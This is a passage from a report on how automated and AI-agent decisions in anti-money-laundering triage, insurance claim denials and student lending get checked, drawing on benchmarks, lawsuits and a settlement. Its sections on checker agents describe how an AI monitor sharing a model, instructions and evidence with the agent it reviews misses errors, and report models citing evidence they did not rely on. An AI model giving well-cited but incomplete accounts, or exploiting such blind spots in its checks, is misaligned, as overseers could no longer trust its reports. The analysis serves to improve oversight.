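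Cost pushes banks towards lighter checking. In McKinsey's figures for a customer-service task in banking, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of an agent's variable running costs, and the language model only 20 to 25%. One of McKinsey's suggestions for cutting costs is to check a sample of outputs instead of every one, though it warns that in regulated work this is a compliance decision as well as a technical one.

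### Sound citations and missed cases

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested whether an agent makes better decisions when it has to cite its evidence. For each alert, the system collects a small bundle of evidence, including policy extracts, the customer's profile, transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and may cite only items in the bundle. An automatic verifier rejects drafts that cite nonexistent items or give amounts or dates that conflict with the evidence, and the model tries again. The full version also changes or removes key evidence to see whether the recommendation changes.

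The researchers used artificial data because banks rarely release real transactions. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model fitted to confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. In the results below, precision is the share of escalated alerts that were labeled suspicious in the dataset, and recall is the share of alerts labeled suspicious that the system escalated.

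| System | Precision | Recall | Citations that exist | Sentences their sources support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – |
| Machine learning on the transaction network | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% |
| The same, with evidence-change checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% |

Retrieved evidence made the language model much better at both citing and deciding. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and to 0.62 in the full version. But the full version still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the crude fixed rules missed. Because 98% of its citations were valid, an auditor who checked only the citations would find little wrong. The model can also cite evidence without relying on it. When the researchers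 removed a key item of evidence, the version with retrieval alone adjusted its reasoning and citations properly only 57% of the time, compared with 76% for the full version.

### Several models reading the same ten pages

Investigators also search the news for signs that a customer has been involved in crime, a task known as adverse-media screening. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that does this. It searches the web for a name, takes the top ten results, and splits the pages into passages. For each page, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how likely the page is to describe the right person, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activities are. The model then gives an overall risk score based on all these scores and its written reasons.

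Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini, three now fairly old models from different companies, all ranked four groups of people in the same order. Prolific computer scientists averaged between 0.015 and 0.029, politicians and other public officeholders between 0.06 and 0.09, people on regulators' watchlists about 0.17, and people under US sanctions between 0.73 and 0.86.

The gap between the scientists and the sanctioned people is wide, but it is the easiest to find. Prominent researchers have many web pages about their work, while an ordinary customer may have none and share a name with a convicted fraudster. The test labels people by whether they appear on a list, so it does not establish whether the agent understood any particular story.

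The score of 0.17 for people on watchlists may be right, if many of them committed only minor breaches. Or the models may have missed news about them that did not appear in the first ten search results. The agreement among the three models does not show which explanation is true, because all three relied on the same kind of search and read no further than the tenth result. A bank that had one of these models check another would get two similar scores in either case.

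### Transfers that the agent never saw

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such gaps can be when agents trace stolen cryptocurrency. It covers 24 security incidents between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. An agent starts with a few known transfers from each incident. It can look up accounts and transactions, follow the money forwards or backwards, and stop at any point within 50 rounds. It then submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the laundering, which *AMLBench* scores against labels from two earlier studies. Precision is the share of submitted transfers that belong to the case, and recall is the share of the case's transfers that the agent submitted.

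With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, precision averaged 80.8% and recall 59.7%. The averages conceal some very different failures:

| Case | Transfers in the case | Submitted | Precision | Recall | Share of the case's transfers retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
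| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.3% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 100% |

In the PlusToken case, every transfer on the investigating agent's list belonged there, but about 98% of the transfers were missing. A quality-assurance agent that compared the list with its sources would still give it a perfect score, because the investigating agent had never retrieved most of the missing transfers and they weren't in the file.

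In the BadgerDAO case, the agent made an error that a reviewer could catch. It retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only one of them, the clue it had started with, along with five that did not belong. A reviewer with access to the agent's queries and their results, rather than only the final list, could have seen the missing 188.

Fu and colleagues also ran three other OpenAI models on the Bybit case, with the same clues, tools and limit on rounds. None of the four models retrieved more than 2.2% of the relevant transfers on average. Changing the model made little difference to what was missing, at least among OpenAI's models.

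These are extreme cases, and no agent could list 400,000 transfers in 50 rounds. The café alert involves about a dozen payments, so it is more like the smaller incidents. In 18 of the 24 cases, the agent retrieved at least 90% of what it needed. Low recall also exaggerates some failures. In one incident, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had zero value. However, a café that belongs to a large laundering network would look like a small case until somebody traced the money further.

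### Whether a built-in checker is independent

A quality-assurance agent inside the pipeline usually shares several things with the agent it checks. If both run on the same language model, they are likely to make correlated errors. Using a different model reduces this problem but leaves two others.

One limit of having a second agent check the first is that the same team often writes the instructions for both. If the team believes a matching invoice is enough to explain a foreign transfer, it will tell the investigating agent to look for an invoice and the checker to fail any draft that lacks one. A forged invoice would then satisfy both agents. The experiment by Torres and colleagues has a similar limit. Their full system cut the rate of invented policy claims from 14% to 2%, but they measured whether a claim appeared in the policy documents, which they wrote for the test. If a policy was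 bad and the agent applied it faithfully, the answer would still count as correct.

The other is shared evidence, which is probably the most serious of the three because a better checker can't make up for it. In the earlier calculation, the agent wrongly closed 4% of suspicious cases and the checker caught 85% of those errors. That assumed the file contained enough to reveal every error. If it does so for only a share *v* of the wrong closures, the share of suspicious cases that slip through is

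0.04 × (1 − 0.85*v*).

When *v* is one half, this comes to 2.3%, compared with 0.6% when the error is always visible in the file. Even a checker that caught every error visible in the file could not bring it below 2%.

So a checking agent that shares all three lacks the independence that model validation or internal audit requires. Its review is still worth doing, but it is like an analyst rereading their own report. Some of its checks are stronger because ordinary software can confirm them against the bank's records without using a language model, such as whether an invoice exists or whether eleven payments add up to $48,000.

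The designers say they do not rely on the checking agent alone. When FIS announced its project in May, it quoted Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, as saying that every conclusion links back to its source data and "every decision stays with the investigator". Links save time because an analyst can open the cheque image instead of searching for it. McKinsey also expects quality teams, auditors and regulators to follow the links. Supervisors' reviews were hardly independent under the old arrangement either, since a supervisor who signs a narrative has usually had the same training as its author and looks at the same file.

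This reply is fair for errors in what the draft contains but weaker for omissions, because the draft has no link for a payer it leaves out. An analyst at Amalgamated could still open the account and look for that payer, but the projected time savings leave little time for this. The reply also does not apply to a pipeline that closes alerts without human review, which Nadig says Flagright's agents can do for low-risk alerts.

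A bank could instead have the checking agent start from the alert, run its own searches and reach its own conclusion before it sees the draft. That would cost about as much as the original investigation. If the bank devoted half of its network to checking and traceability, the top of McKinsey's range, it could probably afford this for a good share of its alerts. It would be even better if somebody outside the team that built the agent wrote the instructions and chose the sources.

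### Why outcomes rarely settle the matter

A bank seldom learns that it wrongly closed an alert like the café's, and it learns little more from the alerts it reports. It sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN or, in Britain, to the National Crime Agency, and rarely hears whether the report was useful. If it hears nothing, the report may have been useless, it may be one of many in an investigation that will take years, or nobody may have read it. The bank also isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't explain the payments and correct a mistake.

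The industry's figure of 90 to 95% false alarms is also unreliable because of the lack of feedback on closed alerts. A "false alarm" is usually just an alert that an analyst closed, and some of the customers behind those alerts were presumably laundering money.

A bank's thousands of past decisions are the obvious reference labels for testing an agent, but an agent that agrees with 99% of them has learned to behave like the analysts, including where the analysts were wrong. McKinsey cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2% of criminal money flows. Nobody can count undetected crime accurately, and much of the other 98% never triggers an alert. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, past decisions are a poor standard. An agent that found more crime than the analysts would also score worse on this test, because each new discovery would count as a disagreement.

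AMLBench avoids some of this difficulty because its incidents became public and every transfer is on an open ledger. A bank sees only its own side of most payments and can't follow the money once it reaches an account elsewhere. Fraud detection is also easier to test, since victims who lose money tend to complain. Starling is training its next AI model on more than 15 billion anonymised transactions and plans to use it for fraud detection first.

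Banks can get only partial evidence of the mistakes their agents make on money-laundering alerts. Whenever a subpoena or police inquiry about a customer arrives, the bank can check whether its agent had earlier closed an alert on that customer and, if so, have an experienced investigator investigate the case again from the original records. This would uncover some real misses in cases the bank did not select itself. It would not give an error rate, because the police ask about only a small and unusual group of customers.

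## Health insurers' claim denials: doctors' sign-off and appeals as checks

Health insurers get feedback that banks lack, because they must tell patients when they refuse a claim, and patients can appeal. In many American states, a doctor employed by the insurer must also review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds.

Two lawsuits, against Cigna and UnitedHealth, concern software that may have left doctors with little role in deciding claims. Neither case has reached trial, and the companies dispute most of the allegations.

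### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. Software checks every claim for a listed test or treatment against those diagnoses. It can approve a match automatically, but a mismatch goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial.

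ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken about five years of full-time work.

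The totals for each doctor come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", which former doctors said counted denials. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about it. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims PxDx approved, so the share it denied is unknown.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. The company says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and never stops anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient left with the bill may well skip the next test. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to decide whether some high-volume, low-cost services are medically necessary. PxDx matches codes against a list and is far simpler than an AI agent.

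Cigna's savings depended on denying claims without reading the files. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor review it, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

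Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, argued that it only identifies claims Cigna has a right to deny, and that reading every file would add to the cost of medicine. His argument is reasonable if the list is correct. An insurer could validate the list once, as a bank validates a monitoring rule, instead of paying doctors to repeat the same comparison thousands of times. But someone would then have to look for patients whose claims were wrongly flagged for denial.

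Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through a Cigna plan, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. The same reasoning could have ruled out payment for any patient being tested for the first time, since such a record would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. By that reviewer's standard, both the original denial and the first appeal decision were wrong.

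### What the Cigna court has decided so far

Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise when it used PxDx, because doctors issued the denials through the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In his view, a plan that requires a medical director's decision can't be read to let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling before trial and had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors let the software decide.

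Cigna won on other points. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that it had been used on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and the three had none. The patients alleged that Cigna routinely hides its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. They would have had trouble finding any, because the records that show which process denied a claim belong to the insurer.

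By August 2026, two of the original patients were still named plaintiffs. In Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides said Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to file their request to represent a wider class, with the trial still set for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

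### UnitedHealth: a prediction of when the patient should leave

The UnitedHealth case involves more serious decisions, about care under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the government programme mainly for people over 65. After a hospital stay, many members need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. If the insurer stops paying while the patient is still there, the patient has to leave or pay the bill.

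A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in care. The subsidiary changed its name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off payment, overriding the patients' own doctors. It also alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't.

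UnitedHealth Group describes a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians. These directors review each patient's clinical information and decide under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff and families plan for the patient's discharge.

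Even on this account, the tool could affect who is denied. Coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. Suppose a prediction leads a coordinator to schedule a review for day 15 instead of day 22. A patient who is still recovering on day 15 now risks losing coverage a week earlier, even if the physician never sees the prediction and judges the case carefully. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, and that coordinators set the schedule using their clinical judgment. Comparing review dates with predicted discharge dates would show how much the tool influences the schedule.

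The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong, since the company may have been paying for unnecessary care before. It also doesn't show how much of the change was due to nH Predict and how much to naviHealth's staff, who took over the work at the same time.

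The same order, from March 2026, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how the tool works, how coordinators and medical directors are paid, evaluated and disciplined, and what the company's internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The plaintiffs may learn from the documents whether staff were free to disagree with the tool, but they won't be able to rerun it.

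UnitedHealth Group still denied the main allegations, including the 1% target, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. No class had been certified at that point. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

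The two lawsuits may never produce an error rate. The Minnesota court dismissed most claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but kept those about whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members paid too much for insurance that lacked the promised review. A jury could accept this without deciding whether any particular patient needed more care. The California court likewise dismissed the claims for the denied benefits themselves, leaving the dispute about how Cigna made its decisions.

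### When a signature is a check

A human approval works as a check only if the person could realistically have reached a different answer. Four facts help to establish this, and the two cases differ on them:

| | PxDx, as reported by ProPublica | nH Predict, as alleged in the complaint | nH Predict, as described by UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per denial | 1.2 seconds on average | Not given | Not given |
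| What the doctor sees | No patient file | Prediction overrides the patient's needs | The patient's clinical information |
| Freedom to disagree | Not reported | Staff punished for departing from the prediction | Coordinators may approve; only physicians deny |
| Rate of disagreement | Not reported | Target of staying within 1% of the prediction | Not given |

An auditor can use review times to prove that a doctor did not check a claim, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But a file that stayed open for ten minutes doesn't prove that the doctor checked it, because the doctor may have been reading something else.

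Extra time doesn't help doctors if, like the checking agents described earlier, they can't see the relevant evidence. Two former Cigna doctors said claims routed for denial lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender.

Coordinators' freedom to disagree with a prediction depends on what happens to them when they do. If the alleged 1% target applied to each patient, a predicted stay of 20 days would leave a coordinator less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to a coordinator's average, one patient could stay longer only if another left sooner. Either way, the coordinator would have a reason not to send a doctor evidence that the prediction was wrong.

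The rate of disagreement is the easiest of the four to measure and the hardest to interpret. Suppose that 10% of proposed denials are wrong, and that a doctor catches 60% of those but also mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones. The share the doctor overturns is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

A doctor who overturned 7.8% of denials at random would have the same rate and catch hardly any of the errors. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign, but a higher rate is informative only if someone knows which denials were wrong. The insurer could plant mistakes, as suggested earlier for bank analysts, by marking some claims for denial that it clearly ought to pay, mixing them into a batch of other denials, and counting how many of them the doctor overturns.

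### Experiments with people who had time to look

Even reviewers who have the evidence in front of them often follow a machine's wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

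These radiologists were looking at the images themselves, so lack of information can't explain the drop. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. An insurer could reduce the risk by having the doctor record a decision from the patient's file before seeing the software's recommendation. The insurer could then also measure how often doctors disagree with the software when they can't copy its answer.

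*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight of AI in lending and hiring. About 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Germany and Italy made decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the system.

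Both experiments took place in artificial settings, where mistakes didn't affect anyone's loan or diagnosis. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful. But an insurer's doctors face quotas and long queues, and ProPublica found that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

### Laws that require a clinician

When Cigna's doctors were signing these denials, Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because its medical directors approved or denied the claims. Judge Drozd was not persuaded, and noted the allegation that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

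Cigna's argument shows the weakness of a law that specifies who must decide but not what that person must do. According to a former official who helped conceive PxDx, staff thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and Cigna's lawyers approved it. The system had been in use for more than a decade when ProPublica reported on it.

Newer laws are more specific. California's SB 1120 has barred AI and other software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity since January 2025. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

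These laws address the doctor's information and independence, but an insurer could still formally comply with a hurried review. To enforce them, a regulator would need records of how long the doctor had the file open, which documents the doctor viewed, and how often the doctor disagreed. The best evidence that the laws work would be a larger fall in wrong denials in states that adopted them than in similar states that did not. Denial rates alone would not be enough, because a law could reduce correct denials too.

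State laws may also do little to help patients in Medicare Advantage, since the Minnesota court ruled that the Medicare Act overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims.

A five-minute review by a doctor would cost $12.50 at an assumed $150 an hour, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. Obtaining the patient's records would add to the cost, perhaps by much more than the doctor's time. Requiring a doctor's review only for denials would let software go on approving straightforward claims, where a mistake costs the insurer money but doesn't leave the patient with the bill.

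### What appeals can measure

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both numbers are often repeated, but UnitedHealth denies both allegations and neither number is well supported.

The 0.2% comes from a brief by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, about plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans are a different type of insurance, mostly for people under 65. The 90% has no published source. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand, that internal appeals or federal administrative law judges reverse over 90% of denials. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, this can only mean 90% of appealed denials. Those are an unusual group of cases, but the plaintiffs use their reversal rate as the tool's error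 rate.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that both numbers were right and described the same patients. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. If every appeal reached the correct result, the insurer would know of 180 wrong denials, or 0.18% of the total, and 20 correct ones. It would know nothing about the other 99,800. If *u* is the share of those that were wrong, the true error rate is

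0.0018 + 0.998*u*.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | True error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18% |
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 20.1% |
| 90% | 90.0% |
| All | 99.98% |

The appeals data fit both the first row, which an insurer could cite, and the fourth, which a plaintiff could cite. More appeals would narrow the range only slowly, because the gap between the lowest and highest possible error rates always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If that estimate was right, the possible error rates would span 95 percentage points.

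For some small bills, the patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases, and the rate among the others is probably lower, because a patient who half expects to lose won't bother. In a nursing facility, though, the patients who most need care may be the least able to gather records and write letters. Those who appeal may simply be the ones with a determined relative or a doctor who has time to help.

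Appeal results are also an imperfect guide to whether a denial was wrong. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient has sent new records, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable on the evidence then available. It may also reverse one because a small claim isn't worth fighting over. And an appeal can fail when it should have succeeded, as van Terheyden's first one did. If appeal decisions are unreliable, even the limits of 0.18% and 99.98% no longer hold.

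Winning an appeal may not fix the problem for long. The complaint alleges that after a patient won, UnitedHealth immediately asked for updated medical records and started the process again, which the company denies. An appeal also corrects only one decision, so the rule or prediction behind it can continue to affect other patients.

### What a random re-review would add

The missing information is about patients who didn't appeal. An insurer can get it much as banks do in below-the-line testing, by having independent doctors decide a random sample of all its denials again from the full records. The insurer should mix in some approved claims, because if every file were a denial, the doctors could guess the original decision.

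Suppose the sample contains 400 denials and the doctors would have paid 80 of them. The estimated error rate is 20%, and the true rate probably lies between 16% and 24%. The appeals in the earlier example were consistent with error rates as far apart as 0.18% and 99.98%. At half an hour per file, reviewing the sample would take 200 hours, twice the time that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials.

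The doctors would sometimes disagree about what a patient needed, so two of them should read at least some of the files separately. If they disagree on 15% of the cases, some of a 20% error rate may reflect differences in the doctors' judgment rather than mistakes by the insurer. They should also judge each nursing stay on what was known when payment stopped, since a patient who later fell at home may have seemed ready to leave.

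The insurer should then compare the error rate in its sample with the success rate of its appeals. If the doctors find errors in 20% of unappealed denials while 90% of appeals succeed, the patients who appeal have stronger cases. If the two rates are similar, most people with good cases are not appealing, and the insurer owes money to many patients who never complained. It could find more of them by looking for what the wrong denials have in common, such as a first vitamin D test, and reopening every denial of that kind.

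## Earnest's student loans: errors that appear only across many decisions

Some faults in lending appear only when somebody compares many decisions, because each refusal has a plausible reason. An investigator can find a wrongly closed alert, or a doctor a wrongly denied claim, by reopening the file, but no single file reveals these lending faults. Massachusetts brought a case of this kind against Earnest Operations, which lends mainly to students and graduates.

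The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. In the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest denies the allegations and says it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

### What the state alleged

Earnest's software assessed applications in three stages. The first two could refuse an applicant quickly, partly through "knockout rules", fixed requirements for getting a loan. The third produced a risk score, and the models recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate.

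Until September 2017, Earnest scored applicants for student loan refinancing partly on their college's "cohort default rate", a government figure for how often the college's former students default on their loans. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The settlement does not give the size of the gap.

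Until June 2023, a knockout rule also refused every non-citizen applicant without a green card, before they had submitted a full application and before anyone had considered their ability to repay.

Human underwriters also caused problems. Until 2018, they could in practice override the model without the senior approval that written policy required. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no instructions on how to weigh them and no set way to record exceptions. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions.

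According to the state, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a legally protected group, such as a race or sex. It also did not test the effect of individual variables or check its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. One of its policies required written certification to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the officer never received any.

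The last allegation was about the reasons Earnest gave for refusals. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. Earnest's staff chose up to three from a drop-down menu, which sometimes left out educational variables that the models used. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model sometimes failed, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused someone, without being able to see inside it. An applicant who receives the wrong reason might spend a year paying off a credit card when the obstacle was their college. The problem of whether an AI system's stated reasons match the causes of its decisions is not limited to Earnest.

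### What Earnest has to do

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. An internal team must oversee the tests and keep an inventory of every lending model, including its training data, parameters and dates of use. Earnest must keep a record of each decision for four years. It can no longer use the cohort default rate, the ranking of an applicant's school or the green-card rule. It must also be able to check that every reason on every refusal notice is accurate.

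These duties would make most of the alleged faults much easier to find. But the settlement sets no numerical limit for a fair-lending test, so Earnest has to decide what counts as a bad result, much as Bank of America did with its missed reports. Earnest may hire an outside reviewer for its first compliance review but doesn't have to. It must report to the state on that review and then annually for three years.

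### Why rereading the files is not enough

Suppose two graduates each earn $55,000 and owe $40,000, and the lender requires a score of 50. The first went to a college where 4% of former students default, and scores 52. The second went to one where 14% default, scores 47 and is refused. A reviewer who opens the second file sees a moderate income, a large debt and a college whose students often fail to repay. The refusal looks reasonable, and so might the next 400 like it. The file doesn't show whether the college's default rate helps predict if this applicant will repay, or which groups lose most when the lender uses it.

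Other faults at Earnest were easier to find. Anyone who read the knockout rules would have seen the green-card requirement, and comparing a single notice with the model's inputs could have shown that the stated reason for refusal was wrong.

### Comparing approval rates

If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

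With few applicants, a gap like this can easily be luck. If each group has 40 people, the lender has approved 24 from one and 18 from the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. A standard test divides the gap by its expected random variation:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where *p* is the approval rate for everyone together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. By convention, a gap is distinguishable from chance if *z* is above 1.96, which here takes about 86 people in each group. But a lender whose true rates are 60% and 45% would still miss the gap about half the time with samples that small, because luck can also shrink it. The table shows how many applicants a lender needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap.

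| True approval rates | Ratio | Relative size of groups | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Equal | About 350 |
| 60% and 45% | 0.75 | Nine to one | About 950 |
| 60% and 57% | 0.95 | Equal | About 8,500 |

Even when the gap between groups is clear, the exact ratio is uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, the true ratio probably lies between 0.69 and 0.82. The lender may also have to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, which adds error.

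A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in income or debt. Analysts usually respond by comparing applicants with similar finances. But if they also compare only applicants from colleges with similar default rates, any gap caused by those rates will disappear from the results. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the lender is fair either, because the lender might charge one group more, or a knockout rule might have removed people before the count began.

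A better test of a suspect variable is to rescore past applications without it. If the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and the model predicts defaults just as well, the lender has little reason to keep the variable. However, the lender has default data only for the people it lent to.

### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers default. Its records show that 5% of its loans went bad, but not how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. An insurer can ask independent doctors to decide a denied claim again from the patient's records, whereas an expert who rereads a loan application can only predict whether the person would have repaid.

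Official requirements do not fill this gap. The commentary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, requires lenders whose scoring systems use age to keep revalidating those systems with their own data, for example by checking the delinquency rate at each score level. This check works only for scores at which the lender made loans. Earnest's settlement likewise requires repayment histories only for loans that Earnest approved and the applicant accepted.

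The most direct remedy is for the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it makes 400 loans of $10,000 to people just below its cut-off, and 15% default. If it loses $6,000 on each default and earns $800 on each of the other loans, the experiment costs $88,000. The lender learns that the default rate just below the cut-off is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. It would break even at a default rate of about 11.8%, so the cut-off looks roughly right. A default rate of 8% would have meant it was turning away profitable customers. The results take years and reveal little about people far below the cut-off. Some borrowers would also end up with debts they can't repay.

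A cheaper option is to buy credit-bureau data and see how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. The data cover only people whom another lender accepted, who are probably better risks than the rest, and their loans may have had different terms. Another option, which costs almost nothing, is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar characteristics. This method, which statisticians call reject inference, assumes much of what the lender is trying to find out.

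Disagreement among underwriters can also help reveal errors. If a lender assigns applications to them at random, the extra loans that lenient underwriters make help show whether applicants rejected by stricter ones would have repaid. Earnest's underwriters had discretion until 2018, but without consistent records of their exceptions, the company would have struggled to make this comparison. Replacing underwriters with a single AI agent removes this evidence, because there are no longer strict and lenient reviewers to compare.

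### Testing language models as loan officers

Language models are not yet standard for scoring credit, and they usually predict less well than established models when working from tables of figures. But they can read documents, so lenders may use them for parts of the work. Researchers often test them by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's name.

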